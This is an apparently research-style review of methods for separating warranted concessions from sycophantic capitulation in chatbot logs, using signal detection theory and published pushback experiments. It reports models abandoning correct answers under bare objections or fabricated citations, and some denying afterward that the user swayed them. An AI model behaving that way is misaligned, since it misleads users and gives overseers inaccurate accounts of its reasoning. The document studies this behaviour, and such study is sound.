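# Telling warranted concession from sycophantic capitulation in unlabeled conversation logs

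## What a concession is and what a log leaves out

In chatbot research, sycophancy means a language model's tendency to go along with the user at the expense of sound judgment. One common form is giving in when the user objects to an answer. Suppose a user asks a chatbot when the bridge in their town opened, and the chatbot answers 1932. The user writes, "No, it was 1934," and the chatbot replies, "You're right, I apologize for the mistake. The bridge opened in 1934."

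The chatbot was right to accept the correction if the bridge opened in 1934, but if it opened in 1932, the chatbot gave up a true answer because a user disagreed. The conversation is word for word the same in both cases. Researchers who want to know how often a chatbot gives in to mistaken users, and who have only the logs, need another way to tell these cases apart. First, they need a fairly strict definition of what to count.

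### Pushback, concession and apology

Pushback is a user message that disputes the model's previous answer. It can include a reason, a rival answer, both or neither. *Not One Belief* (2026) separated the effect of the bare objection ("I think you are wrong") from that of the rival answer that usually comes with it, and found that for short factual answers the rival answer accounted for almost all of the effect. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes six targets of objections: the truth of the claim, the grounds for it, the model's competence, the claim's fit with established knowledge, the model's right to give advice, and the harm its advice might do.

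A model concedes when it both drops its earlier position and adopts the user's. In *Correction or Manipulation?*, Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026) had simulated users argue with seven models, and recorded a concession only when the model adopted the answer the user was pushing. They put hedges, qualified agreement, refusals and switches to a third answer in separate categories. A model that responds to a complaint about its migraine advice by sending the user to a doctor has not conceded, because it dropped its answer without adopting the user's.

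"Are you sure?" is a harder case because the user names no alternative. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) includes an example in which a model correctly gives Brendan Canty's occupation as musician, then switches to poet when the user doubts the answer. The model adopted the only position the user took, that the first answer was wrong, but it came up with "poet" itself.

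A model can apologize or say "You're right" without making a concession. Alnasser and colleagues challenged 14 models with templated objections and had a language model code the 32,340 replies on four layers. The claim layer records whether the model maintains, modifies, abandons or replaces its original claim. The authority layer records whether the model keeps ownership of the answer, passes it to an outside expert or yields to the user. The social layer records the model's stance toward the user (validating, neutral or resistant), and the evidence layer records the support the model gives, from bare assertion to a named source.

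One of their examples shows why the layers need separate codes. A model had answered that the Berlin Wall fell in 1989. When the user objected that this didn't seem correct, the model replied, "You are right! The Berlin Wall fell in 1989. My apologies for the error." The model conceded fully at the social level but left its claim unchanged.

Such replies are common. About a third of the replies contained an explicit apology, and 58.7% of those kept the original claim, compared with 68.1% of the replies without an apology. An apology is therefore only weak evidence that anything changed, and its strength as evidence varies by model. When Qwen 2.5 72B, Mistral 7B or Grok 4.1 apologized, they kept the original claim more than 85% of the time, while Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B dropped it more often than they kept it. Searching a log for "I apologize" would therefore badly overcount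 the Qwen model's concessions.

Unfortunately, the apology is also easier to code. Two human annotators agreed almost perfectly on whether a reply contained one, with a Cohen's kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance) of 0.91. Their kappa for what happened to the claim was only 0.54, or 0.67 when the options were reduced to kept or dropped.

*Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) uses a different rule. Under its grading instructions, a reply that opens with "You are right" and then explains why the user is wrong is often sycophantic, because the explicit agreement misleads. This is a reasonable rule for identifying what misleads people, but it doesn't measure whether the model changed its answer, so the resulting counts are not comparable with counts of changed answers.

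### Who was right

A warranted concession is a concession to a user whose position was correct. In a sycophantic capitulation, a model abandons a correct answer for a mistaken user's position. Assuming the chatbot in the bridge example really has conceded, its concession was warranted if the bridge opened in 1934, as the user said, and a sycophantic capitulation if it opened in 1932, as the model first said.

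The bridge may also have opened in 1933, in which case the user and the model were both wrong and the model replaced one error with another. That concession wasn't warranted, but it doesn't meet the definition of a sycophantic capitulation either, because the model didn't give up a correct answer, even if it yielded in exactly the same way. Experiments tend to exclude this case by design. In *SycEval*, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) always argued for the correct answer when the model had started with a wrong one, as did Basta and colleagues, so one side of the dispute was always right, which isn't guaranteed with real users.

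A fourth case involves no factual dispute. A user asks for a lasagne recipe, gets one with beef, and writes, "No, it has to be vegan." The chatbot apologizes and rewrites the recipe. The first recipe contained no mistake; the user added a requirement afterward, and the chatbot followed it. The annotation scheme in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) has one tag for users who clear up an ambiguity in their own earlier message or correct a misunderstanding, and another for users who explicitly criticize the chatbot. An analyst who doesn't make this distinction will count ordinary instruction-following as capitulation.

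Fact and preference are sometimes hard to tell apart, mostly when people ask for advice. Alnasser and colleagues checked the models' first answers for correctness only on factual questions, because explanations and advice have no single correct answer to compare them with. A user who insists that a draft is ready to submit may well be mistaken, but nobody can check that in a reference work.

### Being right and having a reason

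A concession is reason-based if an argument or evidence in the user's message prompted it, whether or not the user was right. People often treat whether the model had a reason to change its answer and whether the user was right as the same question.

The user who wrote "No, it was 1934" gave no reason. If the date was correct, the concession was warranted but not reason-based, because the chatbot had only the user's word for it and would presumably have accepted 1935 from another user. Suppose instead that the user writes that the plaque on the bridge reads 1934, but the plaque commemorates a later widening of the road and the bridge opened in 1932. The chatbot concedes because of reasonable evidence and ends up wrong. Under the definition above, this is a sycophantic capitulation, though that label is harsh for a mistake that a careful person might also have made.

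In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue firmly for judging an update by the reasons for it. They call an update "warranted" if the support available at the time justified it, whether or not the answer turned out to be correct. (Their "warranted" is therefore close to "well supported", and differs from the sense that requires the user to be correct.) They argue that the model doesn't know the true answer. Credible evidence can point the wrong way and a bare assertion can happen to be true, so judging by the outcome would hold the model responsible for information it could not have used. This seems right as a standard for the model's conduct. It is less useful to the person who ends up with the wrong date, and anyone measuring how much misinformation a chatbot passes on still has to ask who was right.

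*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) builds a benchmark on a similar standard. A model should hold a supported position while the reasons stay the same and revise it when new facts or arguments justify a change. Ma and colleagues distinguish "unsupported-yielding", in which a model drops a correct answer after an objection that gives no reason, from "rational-updating", in which it corrects a wrong answer after reading real evidence, such as a reference note naming Max Bruch as the composer of a violin concerto. These definitions don't cover cases where the user is right but gives no reason, or is wrong but gives a good one.

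Somebody working from logs needs different evidence for the two questions. Whether the user was right depends on facts outside the conversation, but the text mostly shows whether the user offered a reason. That reason can be hollow, though. Basta and colleagues sort the grounds of an objection into absent, uncheckable and checkable, and they class a citation the model can't look up as uncheckable, since it resembles evidence and may be invented. A true claim can also come with invented support. The test data for *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) include objections that argue for the correct answer with a fabricated paper.

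The model can also find its own reason to concede. A bare "that's wrong" may lead it to redo a sum and discover a mistake, which gives it good grounds for changing its answer even though the user supplied none. This is much less likely to happen with a fact such as the opening date of a bridge than with arithmetic.

### Two meanings of sycophancy

Fanous and colleagues define sycophancy by outcome. They asked three models mathematical and medical questions, rebutted each answer, and called any change in correctness sycophantic. A change from right to wrong is "regressive sycophancy" and a change from wrong to right is "progressive sycophancy". By this definition, a chatbot that accepts the true date of the bridge shows progressive sycophancy, and most of the sycophancy they reported (43.52 of 58.19 percentage points) was progressive. They do say that agreeing with a correct user is desirable,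 but their total still combines corrections and capitulations under one name. *Don't Blame The Preferences* still uses these labels.

Pulipaka and colleagues object to this merging, and tested its effect by rerunning the protocol on 400 questions with a newer model, GPT-5.6-Luna. With the stronger of two automated graders, the protocol flagged 40 replies as sycophantic, and the team's own judge cleared 20 of those. The team read all 20. In nine, the model had corrected a wrong answer. In the other eleven, it had kept a correct answer and the grader had misread the phrasing. Seven of these eleven opened with a courtesy such as "You are partly right", which is the Berlin Wall problem again. The nine valid corrections are also hard to interpret. The rebuttals in this test included a fabricated citation, and we can't tell from the result whether the model changed its answer because of that citation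 or because it reconsidered the question.

Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, propose a narrower definition. They describe sycophancy as a boundary failure between social alignment (being polite, warm and supportive) and epistemic integrity, their term for staying grounded in truth and evidence and correcting the user where appropriate. A reply is sycophantic only if it meets three conditions:

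- The user has expressed or implied a belief, preference or self-image, which includes pushing back on an earlier answer.
- The reply shifts meaningfully toward it.
- The shift damages epistemic integrity, for instance by making the reply less accurate, more certain than it should be, or less independent in its reasoning.

Warmth alone doesn't count as sycophancy, and neither does changing an answer in response to new evidence. So if a user cites a genuine plaque and gives the correct date, the model's change of answer no longer counts as sycophancy, even the progressive kind.

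A concession is still hard to classify when the user is right but gives no reason. The reply has become more accurate, which counts against damage. But a model that dropped its own reasoning merely to agree with the user has lost independence, which Li and colleagues treat as damage in its own right. Their definition seems to allow a concession to be both warranted and sycophantic. Limiting sycophantic capitulation to cases where the model gives up a correct answer avoids this overlap, but it gives the model credit for luck.

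Li and colleagues also let annotators answer "indeterminate" when there is too little context to decide, which many logged conversations would need. In a pilot on 48 invented interactions, three annotators reached a Krippendorff's alpha (another measure of agreement beyond chance) of 0.67 on the final label. Two of the three had co-written the paper, and real conversations are likely to be harder to label.

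### What a log holds

A log holds the text of both sides' messages in order, usually with some details such as the date and the model version. The best-known public example is WildChat, which *WildClaims* (2025) describes as a collection of over one million real conversations between users and ChatGPT. In most messages, users aren't disputing anything. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) classifies 27.07% of WildChat messages as opening requests, 40.40% as new requests later in a conversation, and 26.51% as renewed attempts at the same request with some feedback attached. Pushback on facts must fall in that last group, along with feedback that disputes no facts, such as a request to make a lasagne recipe vegan.

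"Unlabeled" means that nobody has marked which answer was correct. Unlike a benchmark question, which comes with a reference answer, a logged dispute over a date contains only the user's date and the chatbot's, with nothing to check them against. Thumbs-up ratings can't replace the missing label. Shapira and colleagues note, citing earlier work, that people give higher ratings to replies that affirm them, so a satisfied user may have just been misled.

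A log also shows little about what the model would have answered under other conditions. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) restricts its analysis to questions that the model demonstrably answers correctly under a neutral prompt, to avoid mistaking ignorance for sycophancy. Basta and colleagues asked each question several times and kept only those with a stable answer. A log has only one first answer. If the chatbot's 1932 was close to a guess, giving it up means something different from giving up a date it would have repeated every time.

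The analyst may not be allowed to read the conversations. People tell chatbots about their health, money and marriages, and companies that study these conversations often promise that no person will read them. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) classified a large sample of conversations with an automated, privacy-preserving pipeline, and the HBS AI Institute quotes the researchers' assurance that none of them saw the content of users' messages. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) also relied on automated graders, with manual checks of only a small number of conversations that users had agreed to share.

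The practice isn't universal. *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that Google warns Gemini users not to enter anything they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. Where the restriction holds, the analyst writes instructions for a classifier and gets back counts, so those instructions have to spell out how to tell a correction from a capitulation.

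## Why the rate of concession cannot show how many were warranted

The easiest number to get from such a classifier is the concession rate, the share of pushbacks to which the model concedes. Suppose a company finds that its chatbot concedes to 60% of them. The chatbot could be making many mistakes and correcting them when users complain, or it could be abandoning its answers more or less at random. Collecting more conversations wouldn't show which, because the rate would be 60% in both cases.

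### One number, three unknowns

Let p be the share of pushbacks that come from users who are right. The hit rate, H, is the share of those pushbacks to which the model concedes. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of pushbacks from mistaken users to which it concedes. Then:

concession rate = pH + (1 − p)F

Only the term pH represents warranted concessions, so their share of all concessions is pH divided by the sum. Even with a perfect concession detector, the analyst learns only the sum, not p, H or F.

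Suppose a model gets 10% of its answers wrong, and users object to 36% of the wrong answers and 4% of the right ones. Out of 100,000 answers, users would object to 3,600 of the 10,000 wrong ones and 3,600 of the 90,000 right ones, so half of all objections would come from users who are right. This assumes that one side of every dispute is right. Disputes in which both sides are wrong, like the one over the bridge that actually opened in 1933, would add more unknowns.

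The 36% is at least plausible. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), a study of chatbots that ask clarifying questions, participants reviewed responses with planted faults and could request changes. They named the fault in 38% of the faulty responses, or 30% when the chatbot had asked clarifying questions, though the difference was not statistically significant. They reported noticing the fault in 50% and 40% of cases, respectively, so some people evidently see a mistake and don't mention it.

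Two hypothetical models each receive 1,000 of these pushbacks. Model A concedes to 90% of the users who are right and 30% of those who are wrong. Model B concedes to 60% of users in both groups.

| | Concessions to 500 right users | Concessions to 500 wrong users | All concessions | Warranted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (H = 0.9, F = 0.3) | 450 | 150 | 600 | 75% |
| Model B (H = 0.6, F = 0.6) | 300 | 300 | 600 | 50% |

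Both models have a concession rate of 60%, but B makes twice as many sycophantic capitulations as A. The rate alone doesn't limit the share of concessions that were warranted. Every concession would be warranted if 60% of users were right and the model conceded only to them, and none would be if 60% were wrong and it conceded only to them.

Knowing p narrows the range of possible warranted shares considerably. If p is one half and the model concedes to right users at least as often as to wrong ones, the warranted share lies between 50% (model B) and 83% (a model that concedes to all 500 right users and 100 wrong ones). The log also gives the rate of pushback, here 7.2% of answers, but this depends on the model's error rate and on how often users object to correct and to incorrect answers, none of which the log shows separately.

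### Discrimination and readiness to concede

Model A is better than Model B at telling right users from wrong ones, which is a different property from conceding often. Signal detection theory has a standard way to separate the two. In the theory, as *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) describes it, an observer reports a signal whenever the evidence for it exceeds a threshold. For concessions, the signal is that the user is right. Each pushback comes with some evidence for the user's side, usually more if the user is right, and the model concedes when that evidence exceeds its threshold.

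Two formulas turn H and F into measures of discrimination, d′ ("d-prime"), and readiness to concede, c:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½(z(H) + z(F))

The function z takes a share and gives the point on the standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the mean, that has that share of the curve below it. So z of 50% is 0, z of 84% is about 1, and z of 16% is about −1. The theory assumes one bell curve of evidence for right users and another of equal width for wrong users. The distance between their centers is d′, and the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the centers is c. A negative c means the model gives way easily.

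For model A, z(0.9) is 1.28 and z(0.3) is −0.52, so d′ is about 1.81 and c about −0.38. For model B, both z-values are 0.25, so d′ is zero and c about −0.25. B's concessions are unrelated to whether the user is right. But A has the lower threshold, so an analyst who looked only at readiness to concede would wrongly pick A as the more sycophantic model.

The warranted share can mislead too, even when the analyst knows it exactly. Suppose a developer instructs model A to stand its ground, and H falls to 0.7 and F to 0.1. The model now concedes 400 times in 1,000, and 350 of those concessions are warranted, so the warranted share rises from 75% to 87.5%. But d′ is still 1.81, so the model is no better at telling who is right. Only c has changed, from −0.38 to +0.38. And 150 users who were right now fail to get a correction, up from 50. Whether the change is an improvement depends on how much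 harm each kind of mistake does. For this reason, Basta and colleagues report d′ and c for concessions alongside H and F in an October 2026 experiment.

### What happens when the model gets more accurate

Suppose the company releases a new version of model A that gets only 2% of its answers wrong. Users object to wrong and right answers at the same rates as before, and H and F stay at 0.9 and 0.3. Because there are now far fewer wrong answers to object to, only about 155 of every 1,000 pushbacks come from users who are right. The model concedes to 140 of those users and to 253 of the 845 who are wrong. Its concession rate has fallen from 60% to 39%, and the warranted share of its concessions has fallen from 75% to about 36%.

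The new version behaves the same under pushback as the old one, with d′ still at 1.81. Capitulations rise slightly, from 1,080 to 1,176 per 100,000 answers, because mistaken users have more right answers to dispute. Warranted concessions fall from 3,240 to 648 because most of the errors that prompted them are gone. Someone who tracked the concession rate would therefore wrongly report that the new version is less sycophantic, and someone who had experts judge a sample of concessions would wrongly report that it is much more sycophantic.

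The shift is large enough to hide an improvement. If the new version also conceded less often to mistaken users, with F down from 0.3 to 0.2, its warranted share would be about 45%, still far below the old version's 75%.

The error rate also affects whether conceding does more good than harm. In every 1,000 pushbacks, the old version fixed 450 errors and gave up 150 right answers, while the new one fixes 140 and gives up 253. With these users, conceding loses more right answers than it fixes errors once the error rate drops below about 3.6%. The setting that concedes less readily (H = 0.7, F = 0.1) would still fix slightly more answers than it lost at a 2% error rate, 109 against 84. So a more accurate model should probably concede less readily, and a falling concession rate between generations may be what a developer wants.

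Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, works out the same balance for a challenge that follows every answer, right or wrong. Four small open models answered multiple-choice questions, and each then got the reply "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The challenge raises accuracy only if a model's initial accuracy is below a break-even point, which is the rate at which it corrects wrong answers divided by the sum of that rate and the rate at which it abandons right ones. With room for a full reply, Qwen3-4B corrected 43.2% of its wrong answers on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and abandoned 13.6% of its right ones, so its break-even point was 76%. Its initial accuracy was 66.0%, and the challenge raised it by 5.7 points. A model with the same two rates that started at 90% would lose about 8 points.

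In practice, H and F don't stay fixed as the error rate falls. On the easier ARC-Challenge questions, where Qwen3-4B started at 85.9% accuracy, it abandoned only 3.6% of its right answers and corrected 49.6% of its wrong ones, so it still gained 3.9 points. Holding H and F fixed helps isolate the effect of a lower error rate, but it doesn't predict how much accuracy will change.

Users may also object to a smaller share of a better model's wrong answers. *ChatBench* (2025) had people answer benchmark questions with a chatbot's help and counted how often they got the right answer even though the chatbot's last answer was wrong. This happened much more often with Llama-3.1-8B than with the stronger GPT-4o. Choosing a different answer isn't the same as objecting in the chat, but the result suggests that a better model's remaining mistakes are harder to catch. If users of the new version of model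 A objected to only 18% of its wrong answers, the warranted share of its concessions would fall further, to about 22%.

A fair comparison between model generations therefore needs H and F for each one, applied to the same mix of right and wrong users. A chart of raw concession rates over several releases mostly mixes changes in accuracy, users and the model's response to pushback.

### What a bare objection is worth

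So far, p has described the whole log. It is also the probability that an individual answer is wrong, given that a user has objected to it. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an answer is wrong after an objection equal the odds before it multiplied by how many times more likely users are to object to a wrong answer than to a right one. In the invented example, the odds start at 1:9. Users object to 36% of wrong answers and 4% of right ones, so an objection multiplies the odds by 9, to 1:1. The probability of an error rises from 10% to 50%, even if the user gives no reason for objecting.

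The same arithmetic gives the odds that a concession was warranted, which depend on the model's accuracy, the users' selectivity and the model's own selectivity. Model A is three times as likely to concede to a right user as to a wrong one, so the odds for one of its concessions are 1:9 times 9 times 3, or 3:1. With a 2% error rate, they are 1:49 times 9 times 3, or 27:49, a probability of about 36%.

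Philosophers who write about disagreement make the similar point that how much a disagreement counts depends on how likely the other person is to be right. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018), you remember the piano in your childhood home standing in the living room, and your sister remembers it in the den. She offers no argument, but her disagreement alone is a good reason for doubt because she lived there too and her memory is about as good as yours. A child's opinion that hell is at the center of the earth doesn't give you a good reason to doubt your own view.

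Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, offers some evidence from WildChat on how selectively real users object. The study used replies in which the chatbot clearly challenged or endorsed a user's claim. Language models judged whether the chatbot was correct and whether the user's next message pushed back. After a challenge, users pushed back 19.3% of the time if the chatbot was correct and 23.8% if it was incorrect. After an endorsement, the figures were 7.2% and 12.2%. Users were therefore only 1.2 to 1.7 times as likely to object when the chatbot was wrong, compared with 9 times in the invented example. When a second model relabeled a smaller set of challenges, the ratio was about 1.9.

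With ratios like these, an objection would raise a 10% chance of error to between 12% and 18%, and 29% to 39% of model A's concessions would be warranted. A ratio of 9 seems too high for ordinary factual disputes, but these ratios are probably too low. The two judging models agreed only moderately on which positions were correct (a kappa of 0.52), and random labeling errors pull such ratios toward 1. The sample also consists of replies about claims the users had made themselves, and people may be less open to the facts in such cases than when they check a date in a chatbot's answer.

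Even weakly selective objections can be useful to a model. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) planted errors in responses to difficult prompts, mostly about code, mathematics and logic, and asked two models to improve the responses. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 86.3% of the errors without any feedback and 89.7% when told only that there was a problem. The much smaller Qwen3-8B went from 49.2% to 59.5%. Every response in this test contained an error, so the feedback was always true, and the test doesn't show how many good responses the same message would have spoiled.

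In Lee's experiment, by contrast, the challenge followed every answer, so it carried no information about which ones were wrong. The Qwen models still became more accurate when they could write a full reply. When limited to 96 tokens (a few sentences), they did not improve, which suggests that the benefit came from working through the question again. An objection can thus help both as evidence that an answer is wrong and as a prompt to recheck it, and rechecking is useful even if the user objects to every answer.

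Answers also differ in how likely they are to be wrong before anyone objects. With users as selective as the invented ones, an objection raises the chance that an answer is wrong from 0.1% to just under 1%, or from 50% to 90% if the answer was a coin-flip guess. A model responding sensibly to the same four words would drop the guess and keep the other answer. The models that Lee tested don't follow this pattern very closely. Qwen3-4B, for example, abandoned 11.3% of the right answers it had given with at least 90% confidence.

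### "No new argument, therefore sycophancy"

An analyst who can't check facts might classify concessions by whether the user offered a reason. *SWAY* (2026) argues that a model is behaving rationally when it revises its answer because of new evidence or a compelling argument, but is responding to social pressure when it does so because the user sounds certain and adds nothing new. The benchmark of Pulipaka and colleagues is based on much the same principle.

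Suppose that all 1,000 pushbacks in the invented example are bare objections. The rule then classifies all 600 of model A's concessions as sycophantic, although 450 of them corrected an error. Model B also scores 600, so the score can't distinguish a model that discriminates fairly well from one that doesn't discriminate at all. Experiments that build in the rule can miss this problem. The "unsupported-yielding" that Ma and colleagues measure gives F for bare objections but not H, so it can't show how many corrections a model would lose by ignoring those objections.

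One problem is that "no new content" covers quite different messages. In an example from Pulipaka and colleagues, a team lead who suspects that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose tells the model, "I need you to take my side." This plea provides no evidence about the colleague's intentions. But a user who writes "No, it was 1934" may know the date, so the correction is evidence, though often weak. Repeating it a third time adds little.

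Defenders of the rule can reasonably reply that the model may not know how selective its users are. Shapira and colleagues point out that Bayes' rule determines how far a belief should move only if the initial confidence and the informativeness of the source are known, and in ordinary conversation they usually aren't. Methods that score a model's beliefs against Bayes' rule, such as *BASIL* (2025), have to supply these quantities. The user who disputes the date of the bridge may be standing in front of it or misremembering a school trip, and the model receives the same words in both cases.

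The rule is still fairly good advice for the model despite this argument. Even when the odds are 1:1, they don't favor the user's answer over the model's, though they do give the model reason to check again and to express doubt if the check is inconclusive. With users as unselective as those in Huang's data, a model that checks again and finds no mistake should usually keep its answer. But the analyst is trying to count how many users were right, and users may be right even if the model knows nothing about them.

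The rule counts more accurately when users are unlikely to know anything relevant that the model doesn't. Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026) use it under roughly this condition in *Pander Score*. They measure how far a model's expressed support for a claim follows the user's apparent opinion beyond what any new evidence justifies. They chose 349 claims on which users would rarely have such evidence, for example that daily social media use makes adolescents markedly more anxious, and screened out prompts that introduced any. Real users also dispute what their own spreadsheet contains, which error message their code produced and when the bridge in their town opened. They often know more than the model about such things, so a bare objection is the strongest evidence in these disputes, and the rule will misclassify the most corrections there.

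## Experiments in which the right answer is known

Researchers can measure H and F directly if they write the user's side of the dispute themselves. They ask a model questions with reference answers, then have a scripted user object to its answers. Because they know who is right in every exchange, they only have to observe whether the model gives way. These experiments show how well current models distinguish users who are right from users who are wrong, and what makes the models better or worse at it, but they can't be used to determine which concessions in a log were warranted.

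### From flip counts to two rates

In an influential early experiment, Sharma, Tong and colleagues challenged five models with a line like "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and found that the models often gave up correct answers (*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, 2023). They traced the behavior partly to training on human ratings, which reward agreement.

In SycEval, Fanous and colleagues made the user's rebuttals progressively stronger: first a plain contradiction, then a claim of expertise, then a justification, then a fabricated citation. Answers went from wrong to right in 43.52% of cases and from right to wrong in 14.66%. Both figures are shares of all cases, so the roughly three-to-one ratio of corrections to capitulations depends on how often the models started out wrong. If half of the first answers were right, the models corrected 87% of their wrong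 answers (H) and abandoned 29% of their right ones (F), which gives a d′ of about 1.7. If only 30% were right, H was 62%, F was 49% and d′ was about 0.3.

A grader can misread a model's reply even when the reference answer is known. In the SycEval rerun by Pulipaka and colleagues, GPT-4o, the original grader, flagged 93 changes of correctness, while Gemini 3.8 Flash flagged 40 in the same replies, and they agreed on only 29. In Lee's pilot runs, extracting the answer from the text often picked up options that the model had only mentioned. Lee therefore used the model's probabilities for the four option letters, which an analyst can't do with a log that contains only text.

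### The same pressure on right and wrong answers

Basta and colleagues designed their experiment to measure H and F under the same pressure. They gave each of seven models about 1,860 questions on law, health, business, computer science, graduate-level science and competition mathematics. Each model answered every question four times, and the team kept a question only if all four answers agreed. They then sorted each model's remaining questions into a set it got right and a set it got wrong, with at most 150 in each.

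A simulated user then pushed the model to switch to a fixed wrong answer in the first set and to the reference answer in the second. The user's messages followed the same templates in both sets and contained no argument. The user disagreed plainly (sometimes adding an identity, such as being a manager), claimed expertise, cited a textbook, or repeated "No, the answer is..." up to five times. In a control condition, the user only asked the model to double-check. The seven models had about 23,000 of these conversations in total.

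The table gives the results for plain disagreement and for citations.

| Model | H, plain | F, plain | d′, plain | H, citation | F, citation | d′, citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna Pro | 39.5% | 2.8% | 1.63 | 69.7% | 14.0% | 1.58 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 46.0% | 4.0% | 1.64 | 66.7% | 14.0% | 1.50 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 83.0% | 52.7% | 0.89 | 86.4% | 78.0% | 0.32 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 83.9% | 55.5% | 0.85 | 90.5% | 80.7% | 0.44 |
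| Ministral 3 3B | 89.6% | 74.0% | 0.62 | 85.9% | 74.0% | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79.1% | 55.3% | 0.68 | 92.7% | 97.3% | −0.45 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.1% | 98.8% | not interpretable | 98.0% | 96.0% | not interpretable |

Across all four kinds of pressure, d′ was between 1.5 and 1.8 for the two GPT-6 models and below 0.9 for DeepSeek and the Ministral models. Llama conceded to nearly everyone, so its responses vary too little to estimate d′. It changed 4% of its right answers when the user only asked it to double-check, so low confidence in those answers doesn't explain the concessions.

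Every model outside the GPT-6 pair corrected at least 79% of its errors when the user was right. Someone who tested only warranted corrections would rank those models above GPT-6. When a user who was right merely disagreed, the GPT-6 models kept their wrong answer more than half the time. Their correction rate reached about 83% only when the user kept repeating the right answer. Repetition also raised their F to between 21% and 25%.

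These rates determine how strongly a concession indicates that the user was right. Under plain disagreement, GPT-6 Luna Pro was roughly 14 times as likely to concede to a right user as to a wrong one, so a concession multiplies the odds that the user was right by about 14. This estimate is rough because it rests on very few concessions to wrong users. The factor is 1.2 for Ministral 3B and 1 for Llama. It also depends on how the user objected. Under repetition, Luna Pro conceded more readily to right and wrong users alike, so its factor fell to about 4 even though d′ hardly changed.

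Five of the seven models conceded more readily when users cited textbooks than when they simply disagreed. Citations also lowered d′ in four models, DeepSeek and the three Ministrals. The cited textbooks were real when the user was right and invented when the user was wrong, so a model that recognized the real ones should have been better at telling right users from wrong ones. But DeepSeek conceded to 97.3% of the users who cited invented textbooks. Its d′ was slightly below zero, though the confidence interval just included zero. An analyst who takes a cited source as a sign that a concession was warranted would therefore make many mistakes with these models.

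More forceful wording had little effect. When the pressure rose over three turns, models were nearly always most likely to concede on the first turn. The GPT-6 models conceded less often to strongly worded statements than to mild ones. The first objection in a logged dispute probably deserves the most attention.

Basta and colleagues also asked the models afterward whether the user's message had changed their answer. The models' denials don't help an analyst distinguish capitulation from warranted concession. Ministral 8B denied the user's influence after 30.5% of its concessions to users who were wrong and about a third of its concessions to users who were right. For most other models, both figures were below 10%. Human coders agreed only moderately when coding these explanations (a kappa of 0.47, against 0.91 for whether the model had conceded).

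A second study by the same team gave the models a way to check whether they should comply. They acted as customer-support agents and were allowed to change an account's email address only if a system message confirmed the user's identity. Five of the seven, including Llama, never made the change without confirmation, and they made it for at least 98% of verified users. Llama evidently won't do whatever a user demands, even though it conceded almost every time on exam questions.

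### Does suppressing capitulation also suppress correction?

Basta and colleagues tried instructing three models to give way only for good reasons. They told each model to treat insistence or claimed expertise as a reason to check again, to change its answer only if an argument or fact held up, and to ask for a reason if the user gave none.

When users claimed expertise, GPT-6 Luna's F fell from 6.7% to 0.7% and its H fell from 60.8% to 31.9%. Its d′ rose from 1.75 to 1.86, well within the margin of error, and fell when users simply disagreed. If half the users were right, nearly all of Luna's remaining concessions would be warranted, but it would not concede to about two thirds of the users who were right. Llama's F under claimed expertise dropped from 97% to 11% and its H from 99% to 38%. The team found better discrimination for Llama, but part of the gain may come from measuring a model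 that had previously conceded to nearly everyone. Ministral 3B barely responded to the instruction.

Ma and colleagues tested four small open models on four sets of questions. When a model was right, a user suggested a wrong answer and asked whether the model was sure. When a model was wrong, it got a note supporting the correct answer. Before any additional training, Llama-3.1-8B gave up 70.5% of its right answers under pressure and corrected 60.7% of its wrong ones after reading the note. Qwen3-8B gave up only 17.1% and corrected 53.7%, so one model can resist pressure much better than another without being much worse at using evidence.

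The team then trained each model on examples of keeping a right answer under pressure. In three of the four models, this reduced capitulation on every question set, but on three of the four sets it also made the model worse at using evidence. The largest loss was for Llama-3.1-8B on a fact-verification set, where capitulation fell by 33 percentage points but correction fell by 49 to 54 points, depending on whether the note was presented as a reference or as the user's own view. On questions about obscure people and things, the same training reduced that model's capitulation by 42 points and increased correction by about 10. Qwen3-8B, which rarely capitulated before training, did so more often afterward. Training on both skills together helped, but every model still had at least one question set on which the two skills did not both improve.

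Every note in this experiment supported the correct answer, so a model that believed every note would appear to update perfectly. The experiment shows that resistance to pressure can make a model somewhat less responsive to evidence, but it can't show whether the models weighed the evidence or simply accepted it.

Shapira and colleagues varied who made the claim. They gave four frontier models and two open ones multiple-choice questions with an added claim, attributed either to the user or to a source described as trustworthy, such as an expert or a textbook. Half of the claims were correct. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of the user's answers and 27% of the trusted source's, while Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%. Instructions that discouraged deference to the user also reduced deference to the source, and the two drops had a correlation of 0.87 across the frontier models.

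The team interprets this as a trade-off between sycophancy and useful updating, and warns that less sycophantic models may just be more stubborn. A model that adopted every correct assertion and no incorrect one would average 50%. If the average weights both halves equally, Sonnet 5's 98% means it adopted at least 96% of the wrong answers attributed to a trusted source. The team considers it reasonable to follow an apparently reliable source even when the source turns out to be wrong. But if models are judged by whether the answers they adopt are correct, 98% is a poor result, and Opus 5's 27% could reflect either stubbornness or fairly good discrimination between correct and incorrect assertions.

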